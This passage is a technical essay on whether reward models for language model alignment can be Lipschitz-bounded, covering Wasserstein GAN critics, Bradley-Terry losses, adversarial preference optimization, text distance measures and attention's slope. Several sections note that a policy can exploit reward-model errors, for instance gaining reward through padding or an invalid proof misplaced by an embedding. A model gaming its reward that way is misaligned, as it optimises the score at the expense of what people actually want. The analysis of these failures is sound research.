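A zero-centred penalty removes the problem by penalising any slope at all. Adding (γ/2)ψ² to the critic's loss changes its equation to

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta - \gamma\psi.$$

The extra term damps the oscillation, like friction on a pendulum. For γ = 1, each cycle shrinks the oscillation to less than 3% of its previous size, and both parameters approach 0. In larger networks, the penalty is the average squared norm of the gradient at the real samples (R1) or at the generated samples (R2).

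With this penalty, the critic's gap no longer measures the Wasserstein distance. If the samples stay at θ, the critic's slope settles at −θ/γ and its gap at θ²/γ, so doubling the distance between the samples and the data doubles the slope and quadruples the gap. The slope still points towards the data and shrinks to zero as the samples reach it, which lets the generator stop.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) builds on this approach. It applies zero-centred penalties at both real and generated images and reports better results than StyleGAN2, an established image generator, on several standard datasets. Its discriminator learns from the difference between the scores of a real and a generated image, passed through a sigmoid. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the real image in place of the preferred response. The method penalises steep scores, but it does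 not target a slope of 1 or estimate the Wasserstein distance.

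## A reward model in the place of the critic

A discriminator that learns from the Bradley-Terry loss can also be trained against a language model. High-quality answers replace the real images, the language model's answers replace the generated ones, and the discriminator serves as the reward model. Cheng and colleagues used this setup in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023). Their models are old and small by current standards, but the researchers compare their objective directly with a Wasserstein GAN's and also tried training a reward model on the critic's loss.

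### The two games

A Wasserstein GAN solves

$$\min_g \; \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)].$$

With the sign reversed to match, Cheng and colleagues' game is

$$\max_r \; \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{gold}}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x, y)]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_r) < \eta_2, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) < \eta_1.$$

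Training the reward model r widens the gap between the average scores of the "gold" answers and the policy's answers, and training the policy narrows it. P stands for the probabilities that people prefer one response to another, and Q_r for the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula derives from r. The minimum and maximum come in a different order in the two games, but in practice both methods alternate between updating one network and the other.

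Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their gap is "not rigorously a Wasserstein distance" because the reward model is not Lipschitz. They assert this without measuring the slope of any reward model. Their conclusion still holds, because duality requires one slope limit for every function that training could reach, and this game does not set one.

### What replaces the slope limit

Cheng and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein GAN constrains only the critic, while their game constrains both players. In practice, the limit on KL(P‖Q_r) becomes an extra loss term, and the reward model minimises

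$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\text{gold answers over policy answers}) + \beta_2 \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\text{human comparisons}).$$

The human comparisons constrain only the difference in score between the two responses in each pair. Adding 1,000 points to the score of a response outside the training data doesn't change the loss. Adding 1,000 points to every response to a particular prompt doesn't change it either, so responses to two nearly identical prompts can have very different scores. Even on the training data, a strong preference between two similar responses requires the reward to change steeply between them.

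The game's other safeguard is the Bradley-Terry loss on the gold answers, which Cheng and colleagues use instead of the plain difference in scores "for training stability". The derivative of this loss with respect to the score gap g has size σ(−g), which falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, while the derivative of the plain difference has size 1 at every gap.

The Bradley-Terry loss therefore slows the growth of the gap but never stops it. In an idealised case where the gap starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the size of the derivative, it reaches 4.6 after 100 units of time under the Bradley-Terry loss and 100 under the plain difference. After 1,000 units, the gaps are 6.9 and 1,000. Neither loss limits the score of a response that appears in no training pair.

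### Margins without a ceiling

A set of comparisons is separable if some reward model in the permitted family ranks every pair correctly. Let the margins of such a model be m₁, …, mₙ, all positive, and multiply all its rewards by c. The loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-c\,m_i}\right),$$

which falls towards 0 as c grows and never reaches a minimum. With margins of 0.5, 1 and 2, the loss is 0.30 at c = 1 and 0.002 at c = 10. The Lipschitz constant is ten times as large at c = 10.

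A single misranked pair prevents this, because its loss grows roughly in proportion to c and eventually outweighs the gains on the other pairs. If several labelers judged every pair and sometimes disagreed, the data would not be separable. But with only one label per pair, the dataset does not record any disagreement, and a large enough network can fit every label, including the mistaken ones.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the problem to the training target. Ordinary training treats the preferred response as the winner with probability 1, which only an infinite difference in reward can produce. The paper recommends targets that reflect how much better one response is. With a target of 90%, the optimal difference in reward is log 9, or about 2.2. This limits the difference in reward but not the slope, because the two responses could still be nearly identical.

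*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that very large margins can change a model's other predictions, even though 99% and 99.99% are both near-certainty. Suppose people prefer response A to B 99% of the time, and B to C 2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that they prefer A to C 67% of the time. If the model learns 99.99% for A over B, the prediction for A over C rises to 99.5%. If it learns 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. When the label favours A over B, each of these errors changes the loss on that pair by only about 0.01.

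### What the Bradley-Terry gap measures

If the gap in the adversarial game is not a Wasserstein distance, it is natural to ask what it is. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the best possible reward for a Bradley-Terry discriminator that separates answers with distribution τ from answers with distribution q:

$$r^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

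where c(x) is any function of the prompt. Averaging this reward over both sides makes c(x) cancel, and the gap for each prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_q[r^*] = \mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \tau).$$

So an ideal discriminator of this kind measures a sum of two KL divergences. Like the KL penalty, this sum does not depend on how similar the texts are.

For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 and t, the best Wasserstein critic has slope 1 and a gap of t between the curves' mean scores. The best Bradley-Terry reward is a straight line with a slope of size t and a gap of t². The reward's slope shrinks to zero as the curves meet, much as it does with a zero-centred penalty, which should help training settle. But if the standard deviation is s, the slope is t/s², which is 10,000 when s = 0.01 and t = 1. If the curves shrink to single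 points, the best gap is infinite unless the points coincide.

The log ratio adds up over the tokens of a long text. If the gold model is 10% more likely than the policy to produce each of a response's 500 tokens, the response's ideal score is about 48 points higher than that of a response to which the two models give the same probability. In Cheng and colleagues' game, the human comparisons move the reward away from this formula, and limited training leaves it well short of the optimum.

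### The reward models that Cheng and colleagues trained

Cheng and colleagues used conversations from Helpful and Harmless, a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses. They set aside about 20,000 queries for the reward models and 66,000 for the policies. The policies were Alpaca and a version of LLaMA-2 trained to follow instructions, each with 7 billion parameters. They started every reward model from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and trained it for one pass over the data.

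GPT-4 wrote most of the gold answers. About 5,000 requests failed because they broke OpenAI's content rules, and Cheng and colleagues filled in each missing answer with one of a few stock refusals. A reward model could learn to recognise those refusals without learning much about quality.

The table gives the reward models' accuracy on about 4,700 human comparisons that were not in their training data. The calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probability of a preference and how often people had that preference.

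| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Human comparisons only, trained further | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| Wasserstein-style loss | 63.94% | 0.067 |
| Full method | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| Full method without human comparisons | 56.58% | 0.167 |

For the Wasserstein-style loss, Cheng and colleagues trained the reward model on the plain difference in scores instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. They do not mention weight clipping, a gradient penalty or any other control on the slope. The training commands published with the *Adversarial Preference Optimization* code do not include one either, although they do not cover this run. The run therefore appears to have used the critic's loss without a Lipschitz constraint.

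Without that constraint, the loss may have no minimum. The human comparisons limit the gap only if widening it would also worsen the predictions for human pairs. The higher calibration error is consistent with this, since inflated margins make predictions overconfident. The plain difference also has a much larger gradient, about 150 times that of the Bradley-Terry loss at a gap of 5, so the same coefficient gives the gold answers far more weight. The experiment is evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss works better than an unconstrained difference, but it does not test a 1-Lipschitz reward model.

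Removing the human comparisons gave the lowest accuracy in the table. The model then learned only to separate gold answers from the policy's, and it agreed with people 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A GAN critic only has to detect differences between two sources, but a reward model also has to rank responses within one source.

Most of the full method's gain seems to come from the GPT-4 answers rather than the adversarial game. Accuracy rose 3.69 points to 66.73% in the first round, when the policy had not yet learned anything from the new reward model. Two more rounds added only 0.83 points, bringing accuracy to 67.56%, and each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points.

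The adversarial reward model improved the policies only slightly. Cheng and colleagues measured the win rate of each trained version of LLaMA-2 against the model before preference training. Under DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, the win rate was 76% with the ordinary reward model and 77.5% with the adversarial one. The largest gain among the three training methods was from 75.5% to 80%. All three methods used the scores only to rank or select among four sampled responses, so a reward model ten times as steep would have produced the same policy if it ranked the responses in the same order.

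### Dividing the reward by K

The scale of the reward also makes no difference in the usual objective, provided that the KL penalty changes with it. Define the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, a relation that Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, also use. Substituting it into the objective for any one prompt gives

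$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence on the right is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the best policy. π* depends on the reward r and the penalty weight β only through r/β, so dividing both by K leaves π* unchanged.

Dividing a reward model by its Lipschitz constant K, if K is finite, makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing the best policy. However, the division does change the model's preference predictions. If K is 10, for example, a margin of 4 shrinks to 0.4, and the preference probability falls from 98% to 60%. Multiplying the margin by 10 before applying the sigmoid would restore the prediction, but that is the same as using the original reward.

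The number that matters for the policy is K/β. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, a K-Lipschitz reward gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} = e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta} \le e^{K d(y, y')/\beta}.$$

With K = 1, β = 0.05 and a distance of 0.1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the best policy can be at most 7.4 times the ratio under the reference model. With K = 10, the limit is about 500 million times. Because the limit also depends on the penalty weight β, the Lipschitz constant alone is little guide to how strongly a policy can exploit a small difference between two texts.

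Some training methods remove the reward's scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and, in its usual form, replaces each score with its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. Dividing every reward by K then changes nothing, even if β stays the same. But a flat reward can still cause problems after normalisation. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reports that, in a toy problem, noise changes the order of a group's scores much more easily when they are too close together. A tight slope limit could cause the same problem if it compressed the scores of similar responses without also reducing the noise.

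### Frozen and retrained scores

If a critic mistakenly gives some region a high score, the generator moves there, and the next critic updates lower the score. A frozen reward model isn't updated, so the mistaken score stays high.

To retrain a reward model, developers need labels for the policy's new responses. GANs need no human labeling, because developers already know which images are real and which are generated. Cheng and colleagues avoid collecting new human judgments by assuming that the gold answer is always better than the policy's. This was reasonable in 2023, with gold answers from GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter policy. As a policy's responses approach the quality of the gold answers, more of these labels become wrong.

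Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, did not use human rankings. They trained a discriminator to tell expert demonstrations from the language model's responses, using the original GAN's kind of loss, and used its score as the reward. In one test, they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to write positive film reviews, and eight of ten samples were positive. Ten samples are too few to establish much. The paper's listed steps for training the discriminator do not include a Lipschitz constraint.

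The scale of the scores can also grow when a reward model is retrained from its previous weights. Cheng and colleagues normally restarted each reward model from the original LLaMA, and the calibration error stayed between 0.025 and 0.033 over three rounds. When they instead continued from the previous round's reward model, the error rose from 0.057 to 0.087 and then 0.093. The policy trained on the continued models had the highest average score in the second round, but training failed in the third. Growing margins between scores would explain the rising error, because each round starts from the margins reached in the previous one. A Wasserstein critic also continues from its previous weights, but its constraint prevents the scale from growing this way.

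### Games with theoretical guarantees

Chu and colleagues criticise earlier adversarial methods, including one by Cheng and colleagues, for often lacking a guarantee that the two players reach an equilibrium, and warn that training can cycle. In their own game, the policy plays against a shift in the preference data, of Wasserstein distance at most ε, rather than against a reward model. They prove that the policy performs at most 2L_R ε worse than the best policy. The constant L_R limits how fast performance can change as the data shifts, so the guarantee is useful only if L_R is reasonably small.

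Chu and colleagues apply the method by measuring the shift in the reward margins rather than in the texts. This makes one Lipschitz condition easy to meet, because the Bradley-Terry loss never changes by more than 1 per unit of margin. This condition does not limit how much the margin can change when someone edits a response.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) assumes a bounded reward in a game between a policy and a reward model. The policy is trained to score higher than its own previous version, while the reward model is trained to make that advantage as small as possible. The reward model must still fit the collected preferences almost as well as the best available one. For the theory, Jia assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights of norm at most B. The rewards of two responses can then differ by at most B times the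 distance between their features, so every reward model in the game has the same Lipschitz bound. This bound is only relative to feature distance, so a small edit to a text could still change its reward a great deal if it changes the features a great deal.

Jia's guarantee also gets weaker as margins grow. It includes a factor of at least 1/σ′, the reciprocal of the sigmoid's slope at the largest permitted margin. That is 57 for a margin of 4 and about 22,000 for a margin of 10. The practical algorithm allows neural networks, replaces the strict requirement to fit the preferences with a loss term, and does not limit the norm of the weights. Jia reports consistent improvements on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but with this algorithm, not with the bounded reward in the theory.

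### Adversarial reward training since 2025

Adversarial training of language models has since become more common, often with the Bradley-Terry loss. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learns from a teacher's responses without access to its probabilities. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and the student trains on those scores with reinforcement learning. The discriminator uses only the Bradley-Terry loss, with no limit on its slope. Warming up both networks before adversarial training was crucial for good results.

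*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) uses a similar game for models that handle images as well as text. It updates the discriminators along with the policy to avoid "reward staleness", in which a fixed reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy, but rewards the policy with the logarithm of the discriminator's probability. That reward can never exceed 0, but its slope is unlimited.

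Another approach still trains the reward model on preferences, but updates it with comparisons built from the policy's own responses. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) does this without further human labels and reports that reducing the mismatch between the reward model and the changing policy improves training. As in Cheng and colleagues' game, the generated comparisons help only to the extent that the rule used to label them agrees with people's preferences.

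Developers can also strengthen a reward model before the policy trains on it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for responses that the reward model scores wrongly and adds them to its training data. The corrected model was more robust, but policies trained on it performed about the same as before or slightly better.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a clearer benefit for the policy when it used adversarially trained reward models to train Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. These policies tended to stay closer to the reference model than policies trained with ordinary reward models, and a language model judge preferred their responses. Increasing adversarial training beyond a medium amount did not significantly improve the judge's scores. Like Terjék's method, which searches for steep pairs of images,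 adversarial training corrects only the failures its search finds.

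## What counts as distance between two texts

A reward model's Lipschitz constant is undefined until someone chooses a distance between texts. For images, most researchers use the Euclidean distance between pixel values, but text has no such default. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the usual Lipschitz constant assumes vectors of real numbers and does not directly apply to text.

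For responses of limited length to a given prompt, a reward model has a finite Lipschitz constant if all scores are finite and different texts are never at distance 0. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 256 tokens can write about 10¹²⁸⁰ responses to a prompt. Because this number is finite, some pair of responses has the largest ratio of score difference to distance, and this ratio is the Lipschitz constant. The useful question for these responses is therefore how large the constant is. Without a length limit, it can be infinite. For example, if the reward is the square of a response's length in characters, adding one character to a response of n characters raises the reward by 2n + 1, which has no upper bound.

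### All texts equally far apart

The simplest choice sets the distance between any two different texts to 1. The cost of a transport plan is then the amount of probability it moves, so the Wasserstein distance is the least probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is the total variation distance. If one model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and another gives each answer half the time, the distance between them is 0.2.

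Under this distance, a reward model is 1-Lipschitz if its highest and lowest scores differ by at most 1. A model with scores between −10 and 10 therefore has a constant of at most 20, even if it gives near-copies very different scores. The constraint limits only the range of the scores, and such a limit works poorly for a GAN critic.

A Lipschitz assumption in a paper can therefore be little more than an assumption that scores are bounded. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) makes a Lipschitz assumption for a method that decides how many continuations a language model should explore at each token. It assumes that the best achievable future score changes by at most Λ times the distance between next-token distributions, measured for example by total variation. It takes Λ to be proportional to the number of tokens left because the score per token is bounded.

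Total variation also ignores meaning. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to name the animal in a picture of a small cat. The reference model favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten" and another favours "table". Measures that compare probabilities token by token, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, put both policies equally far from the reference.

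### Counting edits

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. The unit can be a character or a token, and the choice affects the Lipschitz constant. Adding "not" and a space to "this drug is safe for children" takes four character edits but usually one token edit.

Edit distance makes the Lipschitz constant easier to interpret, because the constant is then the largest change in reward that any single edit can cause. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) points out that if a distance is built up from small steps, it is enough to check the Lipschitz condition on neighbouring pairs. If no single edit changes the reward by more than K, then the rewards of two texts n edits apart differ by at most nK, since a chain of n edits connects them.

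The chain may pass through misspelled or ungrammatical texts, so the check has to include them. A check that covers only fluent texts can miss a large difference in score between two of them if every chain of single edits connecting them passes through a text that isn't fluent. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a response of 1,000 characters has about 200,000 neighbours at one edit. It is feasible to check all the neighbours of one response, but not those of every possible response.

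Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built text classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz under edit distance. They calculated how much each layer of a convolutional network can stretch this distance and divided the layer's output by that amount. For 38.80% of articles in AG-News, a dataset of news articles labeled by topic, they proved that the classifier was right and would stay right after any single edit. For two edits, the figure was 13.93%. These are lower bounds, since the classifier may also withstand edits to articles for which they have no proof. But changing one character rarely changes an article's topic, so the correct answer in this task is stable under small edits.

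The correct reward often changes sharply between texts that are close in edit distance. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg takes one edit and can turn good advice into dangerous advice. The reward model should score the two texts very differently, but a small Lipschitz constant would prevent that.

A Lipschitz constraint based on edit distance hardly limits the difference in score between two very different texts. If two answers are 800 edits apart, a 1-Lipschitz reward model can score one of them up to 800 points higher. It can also add 200 points for 200 characters of padding, so the constraint would do little to stop a policy from gaining reward by writing longer answers.

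### Distance between embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a vector, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so 1 minus the similarity can serve as a distance.

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots this measure against edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, for ten short phrases compared with "Hi there." Greetings such as "Good morning to you." and "Howdy." are closer to it in the embedding than "Hit there." and "Sit there.", even though they need many more edits. A distance based on meaning should order the phrases this way, but the evidence is ten phrases that the researchers picked to illustrate their point.

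The embedding puts the phrases in a sensible order but very close together. The plot's axis for embedding distance ends at 0.14, although 1 minus cosine similarity can be as high as 2. If the reward were 1-Lipschitz under this distance, "Hi there." could score at most about 0.14 higher than "Hit there.", and the Bradley-Terry formula could not predict a preference above 53.5%.

Na and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of distance matters in training. They replaced the KL penalty with other penalties on the policy's next-token probabilities and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with those of a KL-trained policy. With total variation, the new policy won 5% of comparisons on summaries and 38% on dialogue. With a smoothed Wasserstein distance based on token embeddings, it won 61% and 62%. Total variation is itself a Wasserstein distance in which all tokens are equally far apart,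 so the comparison partly tests the choice of distance between tokens. It also reflects how they computed each penalty, since they attribute the poor summaries to unstable training caused by ratios of probabilities in the total variation penalty. Replacing Euclidean distance between embeddings with cosine distance made little difference, as the win rate on summaries was 61% with Euclidean distance and 64% with cosine, each with a margin of 3 to 5 points.

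Jiang and colleagues report a less encouraging result for fixed distances. They added to preference training a term that keeps the policy's internal representations close to the reference model's. When a trained discriminator measured closeness, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 27.8% to 29.7%. With a fixed squared distance between the same kind of representations, the win rate was 27.0%. In this one test, comparing representations helped only when the method of comparison was learned.

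Different embeddings give different distances, so a reward model can have a small Lipschitz constant under one and a large constant under another. An embedding model may also cut off long texts. Two answers that differ only after the cut then get the same vector, so the distance between them is 0, and if their rewards differ, no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

### Why cosine distance breaks the duality

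Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, use cosine distance in an explicit Lipschitz condition. A function f has "similarity-based Lipschitz continuity" if

$$|f(y) - f(y')| \le C(y, y') = 1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{emb}(y), \mathrm{emb}(y')\big)$$

for all responses y and y′. They use it to analyse best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, when it includes a Wasserstein penalty with weight β.

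The condition applies only to the error in the reward, so the reward itself can be arbitrarily steep. By the theorem, the penalised method gives the best worst-case result if the true reward is R − βΔR, where R is the learned reward and ΔR may be any function that satisfies the condition. With β = 0.5, one of the values Ichihara and colleagues selected by tuning, the errors for two responses with a similarity of 0.95 could differ by at most 0.025. They acknowledge that they did not check whether real errors satisfy the condition.

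The proof also has a gap, because 1 minus cosine similarity is not a true distance. It violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Suppose three texts have embeddings that point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The distance across each 45-degree step is 1 − cos 45°, or 0.29, so the two steps add up to 0.59, while the direct distance from 0 to 90 degrees is 1.

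Moving all the probability from the text at 0 degrees to the text at 90 degrees therefore has a transport cost of 1. But a function that satisfies the similarity condition can change by at most 0.29 on each half of the route, so its values at the two ends differ by at most 0.59. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality requires the largest possible difference to equal the transport cost.

Any cost has a dual problem with two functions, f and g, which maximises the average of f under one distribution plus the average of g under the other, subject to f(y) + g(y′) ≤ C(y, y′). The critic's formula requires replacing g with −f. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) and *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) both justify this step with a form of the triangle inequality, |d(x, z) − d(y, z)| ≤ d(x, y). In the example, the best pair of functions reaches the correct value of 1, but f must then fall by at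 least 0.71 between 0 and 45 degrees, while the similarity condition allows a fall of only 0.29.

Weak duality holds even without the triangle inequality, so the penalty is still at least as large as the worst loss that the permitted errors can cause. But the penalised objective is then only a lower bound on the worst-case reward, and the policy that maximises it may not be the best one in the worst case. Na and colleagues avoid this problem in their cosine experiment because their method keeps both dual functions.

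The condition also becomes stricter as more texts fill the space between two others. With nine texts evenly spaced between 0 and 90 degrees, a function can change by at most 0.12 over the whole range, and with 89 texts by at most 0.014. If there were texts at every angle, only constant functions would satisfy the condition. The limit shrinks because 1 − cos θ is roughly θ²/2 for small angles, so halving a step cuts the change allowed across it to about a quarter.

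*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) shows that the angle between two vectors satisfies the triangle inequality. *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) explains that the square root of 1 minus the cosine similarity does too, because it is proportional to the Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1. With this square root as the distance, each half of the route in the example is 0.54 long, so the detour is 1.08 and the direct step is 1.

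Edit distance can also violate the triangle inequality if one divides it by the length of the longer text. The strings "ab" and "aba" are then ⅓ apart, as are "aba" and "ba", but "ab" and "ba" are 1 apart.

### The strongest preference a bound allows

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a constant of K limits how strongly a reward model can prefer one of two responses at distance d:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') \le \sigma(K d).$$

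With K = 1 and d = 1, the ceiling is 73%. Solving for K gives the smallest constant that allows a preference of probability p:

$$K \ge \frac{1}{d} \log \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

For a 95% preference the logarithm is 2.94, so two answers 0.05 apart need a constant of about 59.

Suppose two answers of 1,000 characters differ in one digit, people prefer the correct one 95% of the time, and an embedding gives the pair a cosine similarity of 0.95. The table shows the Lipschitz constant this pair requires under different distances. Two of the rows use measures that are not true distances, but the ceiling on preferences still applies to them because it uses only one pair at a time.

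| Measure of distance | Distance between the answers | Smallest constant |
|---|---|---|
| All texts equally far apart | 1 | 2.9 |
| Character edits | 1 | 2.9 |
| Character edits divided by length | 0.001 | 2,944 |
| 1 minus cosine similarity | 0.05 | 59 |
| Square root of 1 minus cosine similarity | 0.22 | 13 |
| Angle in radians | 0.32 | 9.3 |

The reward model and the preference are the same in every row, so a constant of 2.9 is not better than one of 59. A small constant can even be more restrictive. If all texts are equally far apart, a constant of 2.9 rules out any preference stronger than 95%, even between an excellent answer and nonsense. Under character edits, the same constant puts almost no limit on the preference between two unrelated answers.

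### Are correct preferences smooth?

A Lipschitz limit is harmless only if the preferences the reward model should learn also satisfy it. Whether they do seems to depend on the kind of text.

Reversing the inequality sign in one step of a correct mathematical proof changes almost none of the text, but the altered version proves nothing, and a careful mathematician would choose the original nearly every time. If one sentence in a good essay is made a little weaker, readers might prefer the original 55% of the time. If both pairs are 0.05 apart, a 99% preference for the correct proof requires a Lipschitz constant of 92, while the 55% preference for the better essay requires only 4.

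A reward model with one Lipschitz constant for all texts can't suit both proofs and essays. With a constant of 4, the model can prefer the correct proof with a probability of at most 55%. With a constant of 92, it can represent the preference about the proof, but it can also prefer one essay over another with 99% probability because of a single sentence. A constant large enough for mathematics, code or medical doses does very little to prevent small changes in wording from causing excessive changes in reward.

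The preferences in a dataset may be smoother than the correct ones. If 60% of labelers notice the wrong step and the others choose at random, 80% of them prefer the correct proof, and the constant only has to be 28. A reward model with this limit could fit the labels perfectly, but it would learn to treat the error as less serious than it is.

Ichihara and colleagues put the condition on the error in the reward, but the difficulty remains. If a smooth reward model gives both proofs the same score, its error changes between them by the full difference in true quality, so a smooth reward can have a steep error. For the error to be smooth, the learned reward has to jump in roughly the same places as the true one, and by a similar amount.

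### A representation that separates the answers

One reply is that these examples use the wrong distance. A representation that captured whether a proof is valid would put the two proofs far apart and leave the two essays close together. The correct reward might then have a small Lipschitz constant.

This is possible, and sometimes fairly easy. *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* notes that a sum of distances with positive weights is still a distance. For proofs, one could add 5 to the embedding distance whenever a proof checker accepts one text and rejects the other. The two proofs would then be 5.05 apart, and a 99% preference would need a Lipschitz constant of only 0.91.

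However, the reply makes the condition trivial if taken far enough. Adding the difference in true quality to any distance would automatically make the true reward 1-Lipschitz. An ordinary reward model, like the reward in Jia's theory, already has a finite Lipschitz constant relative to its own final features, no matter how steeply those features change with the text.

A richer representation can place two proofs that are one edit apart far from each other, so the reward no longer has to change sharply between them, but the embedding does. A policy could exploit mistakes in the embedding just as it exploits mistakes in the reward, for example by finding an invalid proof that the embedding places among the valid ones. A separate proof checker helps because it doesn't rely on the preference data. Essays and advice usually have no such checker, and if the representation learns which differences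 matter from the same comparisons as the reward model, it can inherit the same errors.

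## Whether a transformer reward model can be held to a bound

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. Two texts with the same number of tokens become two lists of vectors, and software can compute and differentiate the Euclidean distance between the lists. Under this distance, a transformer's linear layers and activations have finite Lipschitz constants, but attention, the layer through which tokens influence each other, does not.

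### Why attention can be arbitrarily steep

Attention replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text, or in most language models, of those up to its own position. The larger the dot product between two tokens' vectors, the more weight one gives the other. In the simplest case, where each token is a single number and every learned weight is 1, the output for token i is

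$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{x_i x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_i x_j}}.$$

Suppose the tokens are 10, −10 and 0. The last token has a dot product of 0 with all three, so it weights them equally and its output is 0. If the last token moves from 0 to 0.1, its dot products with the other two become 1 and −1. The token at 10 now gets 66% of the weight and the one at −10 gets 9%, so the output rises to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. With the other two tokens at 100 and −100, a move of 0.01 raises the output to about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change.

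Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the slope of dot-product self-attention has no upper limit for vectors of any dimension, unless one of the learned matrices is zero. When a token's vector is zero, the slope of its output grows with the variance of the tokens, which is unlimited if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

If every token in the example has to lie between −10 and 10, the variance cannot exceed 100. More generally, attention has continuous derivatives, so its slope has a maximum on any closed and bounded set, and its Lipschitz constant there is finite. A language model's embeddings are bounded because its vocabulary is finite, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes that the restriction to bounded inputs matters little in practice. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes that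 known upper bounds on the constant grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors.

Many transformers also normalise each vector just before attention, which bounds attention's inputs at every depth. But the normalisation can itself be steep, because it divides a vector by roughly the size of its entries and so magnifies differences between very small vectors. A small constant in the denominator limits this magnification, but with 0.00001 under the square root, a common choice, it can still reach a factor of about 316.

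### When a finite constant is not enough

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, regard the Lipschitz assumption as natural for models with bounded data. They study two generative models, each retrained repeatedly on real data and both models' outputs, some of which people have selected. They prove that the two models converge if the data is bounded, the models and reward functions are Lipschitz, and the share of real data is large enough.

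The assumption is natural if all the proof needs is some finite constant L. But the required share of real data depends on L. Suppose people choose one of four samples each time, no data point has a norm above 1, and the training losses are as well behaved as the theorem allows. The proof then requires the share of synthetic data to stay below

$$\frac{1}{4(c+1)}, \qquad c = 4L\left(1 + \tfrac{L}{2}\right).$$

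With L = 1, the limit is 3.6%. With L = 100, it is about one example in 80,000, and with L = 1,000,000, about one in eight trillion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an experiment with image generators, both models stabilized even though half of the data was real. But for a reward model with a very large L, the theorem gives almost no guarantee about realistic mixtures of data.

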